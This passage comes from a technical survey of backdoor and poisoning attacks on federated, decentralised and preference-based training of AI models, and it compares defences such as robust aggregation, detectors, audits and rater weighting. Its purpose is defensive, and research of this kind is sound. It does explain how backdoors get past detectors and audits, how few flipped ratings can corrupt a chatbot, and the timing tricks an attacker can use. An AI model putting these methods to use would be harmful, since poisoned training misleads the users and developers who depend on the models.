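| 10, from an attacker | 2.86 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.16 |
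| 1.25, from an attacker | 1.11 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| 3, from an honest hospital | 1.46 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 1.16 |

Each of the four robust rules gives the same result for the honest hospital as for the crude attacker. The hospital's patients have more influence only under the plain average, which is also the only rule that lets the crude attacker shift the result by any amount.

Attackers can also be more alike than honest clients. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) argue that malicious clients must behave unusually consistently for a backdoor to survive many rounds of honest training. Their defence flags clients whose updates vary too little and resemble one another too much, as well as clients whose updates are too large. It kept the average attack success rate at about 1.7 percent when clients had different data. The server needs 64 data samples of its own,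 but they don't have to resemble the clients' data.

### How many attackers a rule can tolerate

Methods that compare clients' updates with each other need an honest majority. If three of the five clients are attackers and all send 10, the median is 10. Krum is slightly stricter. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, it requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it tolerates one attacker among five clients and 48 among 100. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because it compares each client's update with the server's own.

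When the server picks only some of the clients, honest clients must be a majority of those it picks, as Hu and colleagues state for their defence. An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee this. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about one round out of 1,500. Over 300 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 18 percent. If 20 of the 100 are malicious, it happens in about one round out of 40.

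Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in 2017 to deal with participants who send arbitrary updates, which can stop a model from learning. Backdoors are harder to handle because the attacker wants training to succeed. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* that a malicious client may need only one round of training to plant a backdoor.

Many later papers assumed that attackers controlled a tenth or more of all clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that in a system with millions of phones, this would mean taking over an enormous number of devices. They put the realistic share at 0.1 percent or less and found that, at that level, simple defences that need little computation, such as norm clipping, were enough. But they studied attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, and backdoors can do damage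 without lowering it. Their argument also depends on the number of clients. One dishonest hospital in a consortium of eight is 12.5 percent of the clients, and in an open network one person may be able to register many machines.

If attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, most rounds contain none. For example, if 0.1 percent of clients are malicious and each round picks 100 clients, about nine rounds in ten have no attackers. Any update that a check discards in those rounds is honest, so the false-positive rate matters at least as much as the detection rate.

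### Results from BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested several of these rules on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of clients malicious. In one test, which ran for 300 rounds, the malicious clients trained on poisoned data whenever the server picked them. In another, they all took part in a single round and sent greatly enlarged updates. The table gives the attack success rate for a simple backdoor in both tests and for IBA, the strongest attack over many rounds.

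| Rule | Simple backdoor, many rounds | Simple backdoor, one round | IBA, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 0% | 100% |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped the enlarged updates but did little against small changes repeated over many rounds. The trimmed mean made the simple backdoor more successful, possibly because it also removed honest values that would have diluted the backdoor. Krum, by contrast, did poorly against the enlarged updates. They were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to select one of them. The server's operator therefore has to know what kind of attack to expect before choosing a rule.

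The simple backdoor got in about as often with the median as with the plain average, but it faded much sooner. After the attack ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50 percent for 6 rounds with the median and 263 with the plain average.

All of these rules took less than 0.6 seconds per round to compute, but they reduce accuracy because the server discards information from honest clients. Without any attack, the plain average reached an accuracy of 74.8 percent, compared with 73.3 for norm clipping, 70.8 for the trimmed mean, 68.2 for Krum and 54.1 for the median. RLR, which reverses the update for weights on which clients disagree about the direction, was the only rule to reduce the success of IBA on CIFAR-10, to 61 percent. Its accuracy without an attack was 27.9 percent.

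Dao and colleagues also tested six detectors, which try to identify malicious updates and remove them. A version of Multi-Krum did best, detecting 82 to 85 percent of malicious updates on CIFAR-10. But the experimenters gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, information that no operator of a real server would have. That is also why it had no false positives in rounds without attackers. Even with this information, it detected 82 percent of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, but the attack still succeeded every time. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, its detection rate fell to between 0.2 and 37 percent.

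In rounds without attackers, FLAME flagged 39 percent of the honest updates and DeepSight, another clustering method, flagged 26 percent. A detector called BackdoorIndicator flagged 99 percent. Against the simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, only 4 percent of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious. Flagging clients at random would have been right at least 10 percent of the time, because at least one of the ten clients in each of these rounds was malicious. The malicious updates must have looked more typical than many of the honest ones.

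### FedSurrogate and its false positives

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of honest clients that a server rejects. In each round, the method first finds the five layers of the model in which the clients' updates differ most in direction, on the assumption that a backdoor is concentrated in a few layers. It then clusters the clients using only those layers and provisionally treats the largest group as honest.

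The server then scores how well each client's weights in both groups fit the overall direction of training, and averages this score over all the rounds so far. A trusted client with an extreme score becomes a suspect, and a suspect with a good record can return at a reduced weight of 0.7. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and counts the result at a weight of 0.3. The suspect's other layers still contribute, so a wrongly flagged client loses only part of its influence.

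Abacha and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on four image collections. FedSurrogate detected between 98.8 and 100 percent of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 9.1 percent of the honest ones. FLAME detected practically all the malicious clients but wrongly flagged about 32 percent of the honest ones, or five of the 16 in each round. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, average accuracy was 69.8 percent with no defence, 66.7 percent with FedSurrogate and 56.8 percent with FLAME. Another method, Snowball, wrongly flagged 88 percent of honest clients and reduced accuracy to 44.9 percent.

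FLAME's detection rate on CIFAR-10 was nearly 100 percent in the FedSurrogate tests, but Dao and colleagues measured about 12 percent for a simple backdoor on the same images. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. All clients took part in every round of the FedSurrogate tests, while a random tenth took part in each round of Dao and colleagues' tests. The malicious clients in the FedSurrogate tests also went through their data five times per round, while honest clients went through theirs twice. More training produces larger changes, which should make malicious clients easier to spot. Detection rates from one paper, including FedSurrogate's own, are therefore a poor guide to what a server would catch in another setting.

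The same experiments show that a detector's effectiveness can depend on how similar the clients' data is. A detector called AlignIns held the average attack success rate to 0.3 percent when all clients had a similar mix of CIFAR-10 classes, but the rate was 61 percent when the clients had different mixes. With FedSurrogate, the rates in the same two conditions were 0.4 percent and 1.8 percent.

FedSurrogate's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4 percent against an attack that concentrated on a few layers. The method kept the attack success rate below 2 percent when up to 35 percent of clients were malicious, but that rate rose to 15 percent when 40 percent were malicious and 75 percent when 45 percent were. The method therefore needs more than an honest majority. Its cumulative scores help an honest client that has one odd round, but they may not help a hospital whose patients are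 unusual in every round.

Similar checks can fail for language models. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost in the Cloud* that one malicious participant in shared training could undermine a model's safety training while two server-side checks detected it only 7 percent of the time.

### When the server sees only the sum

FedSurrogate, Krum and the median all require the server to see each client's update. This is a privacy risk because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Researchers have reconstructed training images from single updates. Secure aggregation removes the risk by hiding the updates behind random masks. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every weight, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds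 all the updates.

In the example with five clients, the server would learn only that the total is 14.3. It could still calculate the average, 2.86, but not the median. It couldn't tell whether one client had sent 10 or all five had sent 2.86.

One way around this is to let software on an isolated machine compare the updates, as the server in Choudhury and colleagues' lung-tumour project could do, but everyone then has to trust that machine. Alternatively, each client can prove something about its hidden update. The client first sends a cryptographic commitment, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the update is true without revealing anything else about it. The most useful simple statement is that the update's length as a vector is within an agreed limit.

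RoFL, which Lycklama and colleagues published in 2023, adds such proofs to secure aggregation. With a limit of 1.5, the client with the update of 10 could not produce a valid proof, so the server would reject its update. The honest hospital would have to shrink its update from 3 to 1.5 before committing to it. The attacker's update of 1.25 would pass. The proofs therefore make norm clipping possible again, which stopped the enlarged updates in BackFed but left the slower attack with a success rate of 49 percent. The server still can't use the median, Krum or clustering, because those require comparing clients' updates with each other.

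The extra data each client must send grows with the size of the model. In RoFL, clients commit to each weight separately, and a commitment takes at least 32 bytes with commonly used elliptic curves, while the weight itself takes 4. For a model with a billion weights, each client would have to send at least 32 gigabytes per round instead of 4, before counting the proofs. The extra data is manageable for the small image models in most federated-learning experiments but not for a large language model on a home connection.

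EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2022, allows a wider choice of checks. A server could, for example, require each hidden update to point in roughly the same direction as a public reference update, much as FLTrust does. Each client splits its update into secret shares and sends one to every other client, and the clients together verify a proof that the update passes the check. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, a round of training a handwritten-digit classifier took 2.4 seconds. But traffic rises quickly with the number of clients, because each exchanges data with all the others, and more than two thirds of the clients must be honest.

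A client could also prove that it carried out the training correctly. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents a system in which the trainer commits to its data and the order of their use, then produces a proof of the training. The verifier learns the model's architecture but not its weights or the data. The proof rules out tampering with the update after training, but it doesn't rule out poisoned data, because a client can train correctly on poisoned data. The system can also include an agreed audit of the hidden data, but someone still has to know what the audit should look for.

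### Checks between stages in an open network

In open-network training, the text is often public, so privacy is less of an obstacle. But in a run like Agora's, where each machine holds only one stage, there are no whole updates to compare, and a corrupted result affects all the later stages before any updates are averaged. The error can grow as it passes through those stages, so an honest machine further along may appear to be at fault.

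*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted checking nodes between the stages. Each node keeps running averages of the results that the machines at a stage send forward and the gradients they send back, which tell earlier stages how to change. It compares every new message with the average using four measures of distance, and flags the message if any of them is outside the normal range. A deviation 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. Otherwise a machine is banned after five violations, and 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation from its record. When a node flags a machine, it also notifies the later nodes so that they don't flag the machines at their stages for the resulting deviations.

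Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. For 9 of 12 kinds of tampering with the forward results, the nodes banned every malicious machine and no honest one, usually within seven steps. They never detected 4 of the 12 kinds of tampering with gradients, but those four raised the model's final loss only slightly, from 3.82 in normal training to between 3.89 and 3.99. With a model of about 4 billion parameters, the detection rate was 69 percent, and in one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, nearly two thirds of the machines the nodes flagged were honest.

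The paper proves that tampering too small to detect can shift the result of training only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. This is reassuring if the attacker wants to ruin the model, but much less so if the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, which hardly changes the loss and may need only a small shift. All the attacks in the experiments were sabotage, so the results don't show whether SENTINEL would catch a backdoor.

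SENTINEL also needs an honest majority at every stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. For machines assigned at random to $p$ stages with $d$ machines each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if the total number of malicious machines $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

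With 16 stages of 100 machines and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula allows about 528 malicious machines out of 1,600, or 33 percent. With 16 stages of 8 machines, as in the main experiment, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. The experimenters avoided this problem by fixing the share of malicious machines at each stage. The method starts with 1,000 warm-up steps using only honest machines, so an operator would have to begin the run on machines it trusts.

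### Filtering shared answers

Some open networks exchange text instead of weights or gradients. In shared reinforcement learning, participants pool their models' responses to questions, and each participant trains its own model on the pool. A simple program rewards a response if its final answer is right. The program doesn't check the reasoning before the answer, so a response can earn the full reward and still contain something harmful.

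Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this for Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised training. In most of their tests, one of four participants was malicious and tried to teach the others' models one of four habits: adding an irrelevant phrase, making a particular arithmetic mistake, importing an outside library into code, or writing needlessly long answers. Without a defence, the phrase appeared in nearly all answers from the honest participants' models after 40 rounds of training, the arithmetic mistake in about 90 percent and the library in more than half. The fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers.

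The first filter uses log-probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce each word or part of a word. Participants had agreed to generate text using only the 50 most likely continuations at each point. A recipient can run an incoming answer through its own copy of the model and reject the answer if any part falls outside the top 50. This stopped the phrase and the library, but not the arithmetic mistake or the long answers. The wrong number was presumably already in the top 50, and the shared model had written the long answers itself. The filter works only if all participants have identical models.

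The second filter uses a language model with 14 billion parameters to check each answer, and gives no reward to answers the model classifies as malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the library from spreading. The arithmetic mistake spread for the first 50 rounds, and then the honest models unlearned it. The long answers got through again because nothing in them was wrong.

The 14-billion-parameter judge accepted under 4 percent of the answers containing the phrase and under 2 percent of those containing the arithmetic mistake, but it also accepted only 75 percent of honest, high-quality answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96 percent of the honest answers but also 37 percent of those containing the phrase. Even the smaller judge was more than nine times as large as the models in the main tests, and every participant had to run it on all incoming answers. Blagoev and colleagues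 did not test an attacker who adapted to either filter, and they point out that someone could write answers to mislead the judge.

### Repeating part of the work

If participants used the same model, shared their random seeds and ran software that gave identical results on every machine, a recipient could regenerate any answer and compare it with the one it received. This check avoids the problem of heterogeneity because an unusual contribution passes as long as the declared work produces it.

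*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) applies update screening to outsourced training. After each training step, the trainer sends the new weights to an auditor and declares which data and settings it used. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights, but freezes most of the model and updates only the last layers. It rejects the step if the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's exceeds a threshold set from the normal variation between honest runs.

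Repeating only the last layers was up to three times faster than the original step. In fine-tuning tests on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the distance increased clearly for most models when the trainer claimed a batch was clean but as little as 10 percent of it was poisoned. For one Llama model, the distance increased clearly only at 50 percent, unless the auditor repeated a few more layers. The auditor has to check one step at a time, because errors from the frozen layers build up over several steps. The method is also a poor fit for LoRA adapters, which usually leave the final layer unchanged.

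The auditor needs the declared data, so this method suits an open network training on public text but not a group of hospitals training on private records. It detects a trainer that departs from the declared recipe, but it misses poison already in the assigned data, because an honest trainer and an honest auditor will both produce the same poisoned update.

The method also requires the trainer and the auditor to have the same hardware, because different graphics cards round numbers differently and the small differences accumulate. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this by controlling the rounding while the auditor repeats the training. A trainer that knows the auditor's hardware and finds $n$ borderline roundings can still choose among $2^n$ slightly different models. But all of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer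 cannot use the choice to add a backdoor of its own design. Hardware also caused much smaller differences than shuffling the training data did.

### How much auditing is enough

Repeating every step would add about a third to the cost of training, even with the faster method. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (July 2026), Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, who also developed that method, ask how few steps a model owner needs to audit. They consider an owner that assigns each training step to one of $n$ outside trainers, $f$ of whom are malicious. Honest steps gradually erase a backdoor, so the attacker has to poison steps faster than honest trainers can undo the effect.

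If the owner chooses trainers at random, a malicious one gets the next step with probability $p = f/n$. Let $\tau$ be the number of poisoned steps that a backdoor needs. If honest steps in between do not undo any of the attacker's progress, the expected time to plant the backdoor is $\tau/p$ steps. If one honest step undoes all of it, the attacker needs $\tau$ poisoned steps in a row, which takes an expected

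$$\frac{1 - p^\tau}{(1-p)\,p^\tau}$$

steps. With a tenth of the trainers malicious and $\tau = 5$, the two answers are 50 and 111,110. Real training falls somewhere in between, and in the experiments with half the trainers malicious, it was close to the attacker's best case. Washing out alone is therefore not a dependable defence.

The owner also audits a share $v$ of the steps and catches a share $d$ of the poisoned ones it audits, which reduces the chance of a successful poisoned step from $p$ to $p(1 - vd)$. Auditing a tenth of the steps with a 90 percent detection rate reduces that chance by only 9 percent. Most of the protection comes from the owner cutting a trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth each time it catches that trainer.

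In a test with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, the attack success rate on a small image model was 99.5 percent without audits and 7.2 percent when the owner audited a tenth of the steps. The audits added about 3 percent to the running time and did not reduce accuracy on normal images. The test simulated the auditor and assumed a detection rate of 90 percent. That assumption still needs testing, because the 2025 paper on which the auditor was modelled reports distances between weights, not a detection rate.

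Auditing 10 percent of steps was enough in one demanding case, but this result doesn't give a general minimum. In the mathematical model, any audit rate above zero eventually reduces the malicious trainers' chance of selection towards zero, but a lower rate takes longer. A rough calculation from the experiment's settings suggests that the malicious half would still receive about 23 percent of the steps after 10,000 steps. A short training run would therefore need a higher audit rate than a long one. The penalty also works only if a trainer cannot return under a new name, which depends on what it costs to join.

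The analysis also assumes that trainers don't know when training will end. If they did, a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in the last few steps, with no honest steps afterward to remove it. The owner could rely less on keeping the end date secret by auditing all of the final steps or running them itself.

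## Turning many people's ratings into one training signal

A developer can read every rating it pays for, whereas a federated server may receive only the sum of participants' updates. If several people rate the same two answers, the developer can also compare their ratings directly, much as Krum compares updates. Honest raters can outvote a careless or malicious one if several people answer the same question and it has a right answer, but in chatbot training, often neither condition holds.

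### Votes and weighted votes

A majority vote takes the answer that most raters chose. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But the vote gives a rater who clicks at random the same weight as an expert.

Dawid and Skene published a remedy in 1979. Their method starts with provisional answers, usually from majority votes, and compares each rater's answers with these to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the provisional answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

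Suppose that Ana is right 95 percent of the time and that Ben and Carl are right 60 percent of the time. Ana prefers answer A, while Ben and Carl prefer B, so B wins the majority vote. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, a rater who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds of their choice by $p/(1-p)$:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.6/0.4)^2} = \frac{19}{2.25} \approx 8.4$$

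The probability that A is better is therefore 89 percent, and the weighting reverses the vote. Outvoting Ana would take eight raters like Ben.

MACE, a method from 2013, assumes that raters give the right label when they try and otherwise spam, following a personal habit such as always clicking on the left. It estimates how often each rater spams and what their habit is. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used MACE to label how long people who posted tweets would stay in a city. The researchers collected five ratings per tweet, threw out about 30 percent for failed checks or random clicking, and then repeatedly removed the rater with the lowest MACE score until agreement passed a threshold.

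Removing the people who disagree is bound to raise agreement, so meeting the threshold doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. Yu and colleagues also combined labels from four language models in the same way, and the two sets of combined labels matched on only 36 percent of the tweets.

### When the minority rater is right

Golden questions can tie reliability estimates to known answers. Without them, a method can judge each rater only by comparison with the other raters. For example, five people might compare two answers about a medicine. Four prefer the more fluent answer, and the fifth, a pharmacist, rejects it because the dose is dangerous. If the method has estimated that each of the five is right 90 percent of the time, it will calculate the odds in favour of the dangerous answer as $9^4/9$, or 729 to 1.

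The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that people make mistakes independently, and four people who don't know the safe dose will all make the same mistake. It then lowers the pharmacist's estimated reliability, although she was the only one who was right. Ana's vote prevailed in the earlier example because she had usually agreed with the consensus on other questions.

The same four-to-one vote could also come from a careless fifth rater, a saboteur or someone with different values. In the pharmacist's case, the developer can look up the dose. That would also expose a vote for the wrong dose, but a single vote doesn't show whether the rater was careless or malicious. The developer can detect sabotage only from a pattern across votes, such as a rater who is accurate on everything except one company's products. A reference book can't settle disagreements over values, such as whether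 a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet, a question that divided raters in a dataset discussed below.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines annotation errors as labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or misunderstood instructions. To identify an error under this definition, the developer needs to know why a person gave a rating, and the record usually doesn't include the reason.

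A developer that suspects tampering shouldn't rely on raters to confirm their past choices, because they may not notice that a choice has been changed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many defended the wrong answer by pointing to its content. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, which made the swaps harder to notice.

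### Most comparisons have only one rating

Estimating how reliable ratings are requires several people to rate the same items, and preference data often lacks this overlap. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that major public preference datasets have either a single rater or only one consensus label. Buying a second rating for every pair doubles the cost, and developers have usually preferred to cover more prompts instead.

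The exceptions show how much disagreement this hides. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual ratings behind two datasets: MultiPref, with four raters for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. Leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The original HelpSteer2 release had only about 10,000 pairs because its makers had dropped those with high disagreement.

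Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs. Length played a part in about 40 percent of them. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and a rater could prefer either without being mistaken. Unclear prompts played a part in about 20 percent of the disputed pairs, and factual errors or broken output in 14 percent of those from MultiPref and 24 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

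Honest raters disagree so often that a second rating is little help in judging whether the first was honest. Wu cites an agreement rate of 63 percent between researchers and raters for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. If second raters agreed with honest ratings at that rate and someone had reversed 10 percent of the ratings, the second raters would dispute about 40 percent of all ratings, and only 16 percent of those would be reversed ones.

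### The reward model as a vote counter

When each pair has one rating, the reward model does the combining. If it gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher and 88 percent if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 100 people rated one pair and 70 chose A, the best gap between the scores would be $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. That gap would be the same whether the other 30 had misclicked or wanted something different.

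When each pair of answers gets only one rating, the model pools votes across similar pairs instead. As it learns how much length matters, a vote for a longer recipe can offset a vote for a shorter answer about tax, even though the two raters never saw the same question and no disagreement was recorded. The usual formula also gives every vote equal weight, so someone who supplies 5 percent of the ratings gets 5 percent of the votes, however unreliable they are.

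The formula also doesn't limit the influence of outliers, as a median would. If the model gives A a probability of 95 percent, a vote for B moves the gap between their scores 19 times as much as a vote for A. This weighting makes the scores match the proportions among honest raters, but it also gives a false vote the most influence when it contradicts a clear consensus.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two answers closer scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained Bradley–Terry models on both datasets and used the difference in scores to identify the disputed pairs. This did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained the models on every individual rating instead of the majority's choice. A chatbot that learns from such scores can end up giving nearly everyone the answer that 70 percent of people prefer.

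The standard test of a reward model, how often it ranks new pairs of answers the way raters did, can also miss corruption. Wu reversed 10 percent of ratings at random, which lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was a better warning sign. It fell to half its normal size when Wu reversed about 16 percent of the ratings for a model with 86 million parameters, or 33 percent for one with 2 billion. But a developer needs a model trained on clean data to know what gap is normal.

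The damage also depended on which ratings Wu reversed. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The ratings most worth checking are therefore the close calls, where a second rater is least able to tell whether the first was wrong.

### Should developers filter disagreement or model it?

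*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in Arabic text, traces the dispute over what to do with dissenting labels. The older view is that each item has one correct label and that combining ratings removes noise. Critics reply that raters still disagree on some tasks however many ratings researchers collect, so the disagreement can't be only noise. Some want to keep every rater's label instead of reducing the labels to one.

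There are practical reasons to filter ratings. The ratings that Yu and colleagues threw out suggest that some raters click at random, and a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the spam and sabotage. A chatbot also has to give some answer, even when its raters disagree.

Still, there is strong evidence against treating all dissent as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of difficult items, individual raters and combinations of raters. In its case study, raters judged how one sentence bears on another, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, a pattern that random clicking would not produce.

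Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed NUTMEG to remove spam while keeping real differences of opinion. It resembles MACE but estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters. They tested it on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five ratings for each of 500 items. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE all recovered the majority's opinions well, but they got worse at recovering the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its reliability estimates also had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which tended to score dissenting raters as unreliable.

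The simulated raters behaved as the method assumes, but real raters may not. The method also needs to know which group each rater belongs to. With five random raters per item, about a third of the items would have no minority rater. If a developer infers the groups from voting behaviour, which Ivey and colleagues suggest is possible, coordinated fake accounts could look like a minority with consistent views. The method might then preserve their sabotage instead of removing it.

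Zhang and colleagues instead changed the reward model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. A wide spread can indicate that people will disagree. On MultiPref, the model predicted raters' choices with 66 percent accuracy, as well as a Bradley–Terry model did. Given one pair of answers that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is not accurate enough for deciding what to delete, but it could help a developer choose which pairs need more raters.

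Filtering out disputed pairs makes sense for questions with checkable answers, if the developer checks the facts rather than just counting votes. For matters of taste or values, the developer should keep the disagreement in the data and decide openly how the chatbot should handle it, for example by having it ask users what they want. If the developer deletes the disputed pairs, the chatbot's behavior on those questions will depend on whatever the model infers from the remaining data.

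### What a small share of corrupted ratings can do

Much of the recent theory concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on rated pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces an answer's score with

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot now gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before this training, and the setting $\beta$ controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. Raising an answer's score means making the chatbot more likely to give it.

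DPO has no reward model to inspect, so there is one fewer place to look for corruption. It is less clear whether DPO is easier to corrupt. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make a chatbot behave in a chosen way. The results suggest that the further the chosen behaviour is from the original model's, the more DPO tends to stay near the original model, compared with RLHF.

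Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who can only reverse existing ratings. Offline RLHF means training on ratings that the developer collected beforehand. For a simplified chatbot, they proved that each reversal shifts the training gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by a fixed amount of at most $2\beta$. To turn the attacker's target into the result of training, the number of reversals must be at least

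$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean data at the target, or how strongly the honest ratings pull away from it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and this pull is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 reversals. A developer that can keep the number below 100 knows that this particular attack cannot fully succeed. Honest ratings that oppose the target add to the pull, so collecting more of them raises the minimum.

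The guarantee covers models that learn weights for a fixed set of features, which is much simpler than retraining a whole language model. The developer also has to know which target to worry about. Because $g^\dagger$ depends on $\beta$, the formula doesn't show whether a lower $\beta$ is safer.

The often-quoted figures of 0.3 to 0.5 percent come from older experiments, which measured different things. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker controlled 0.5 percent of the preference data and could add a trigger to the prompts in that data. The reward model's accuracy fell from 73 to 42 percent on prompts with the trigger but stayed at about 74 percent on ordinary prompts. But according to a later paper on DPO, the attacker had to control at least 4 percent of the data to corrupt the chatbot that learned from the reward model.

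That paper, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), is the source of the 0.5 percent figure for DPO, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs. The attacker chose those pairs using the full dataset and a model trained on it. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed about 4 percent, so much of the difference from RLHF comes from what the attacker knew. A lower $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger. Attacks without a trigger needed far more data, probably because honest ratings contradict a general change in behaviour but almost never contain the trigger. For these attacks, poisoning 25 percent of the pairs, if they were well chosen, had as much effect as poisoning 50 percent at random.

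The 0.3 percent figure comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. In their most extreme case, reversing that share of safety ratings made a reward model favour the attacker's chosen answers nearly every time. Attacks on other tasks usually required reversing between 1 and 10 percent of ratings. These results come from models with roughly 7 billion parameters and don't set a threshold for current systems. *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 models on poisoned preference data, found that larger models were not always more resistant.

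### Which defences worked

Early defences did poorly. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tried only a basic filter based on training loss and called defence an unsolved problem. Wu and colleagues tested several existing poisoning defences, but the attack on safety ratings remained nearly 100 percent effective. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, the better of two statistical detectors flagged 8.6 percent of the poisoned pairs at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, compared with the 5 percent that random flagging would have caught.

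In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked inside the reward model for features linked to safety, such as one that responds to discriminatory content. They used these features to score each preference pair by how strongly it favoured safe answers, then removed a small number with the lowest scores. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs did better on safety tests. But the method targets safety, so it might not catch ratings that favour a company or a false claim. The features also come from a model that has already learned from the suspect data.

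In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai defend against false ratings without trying to find them. They remove the $K$ pairs whose answers differ most in the features the model uses, since reversing those ratings could do the most damage. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The developer needs no clean data, only an upper limit $K$ on the number of reversed ratings.

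They tested this on 160,000 pairs with 30 percent of the ratings reversed, which they call a severe stress test. One measure of the distance from a cleanly trained model is 0 when the two models are identical. The defence reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had reversed exactly the pairs that the defence removes. Removing pairs helped much less against an attacker with a specific target, leaving a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a version of DPO that only held the model closer to its starting point.

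With fewer reversed ratings, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it discards the honest ratings on the same pairs. The developer needs a good estimate of how many ratings an attacker can control, because the guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, and the defence discards more good data if $K$ is too high.

### Votes from ordinary users

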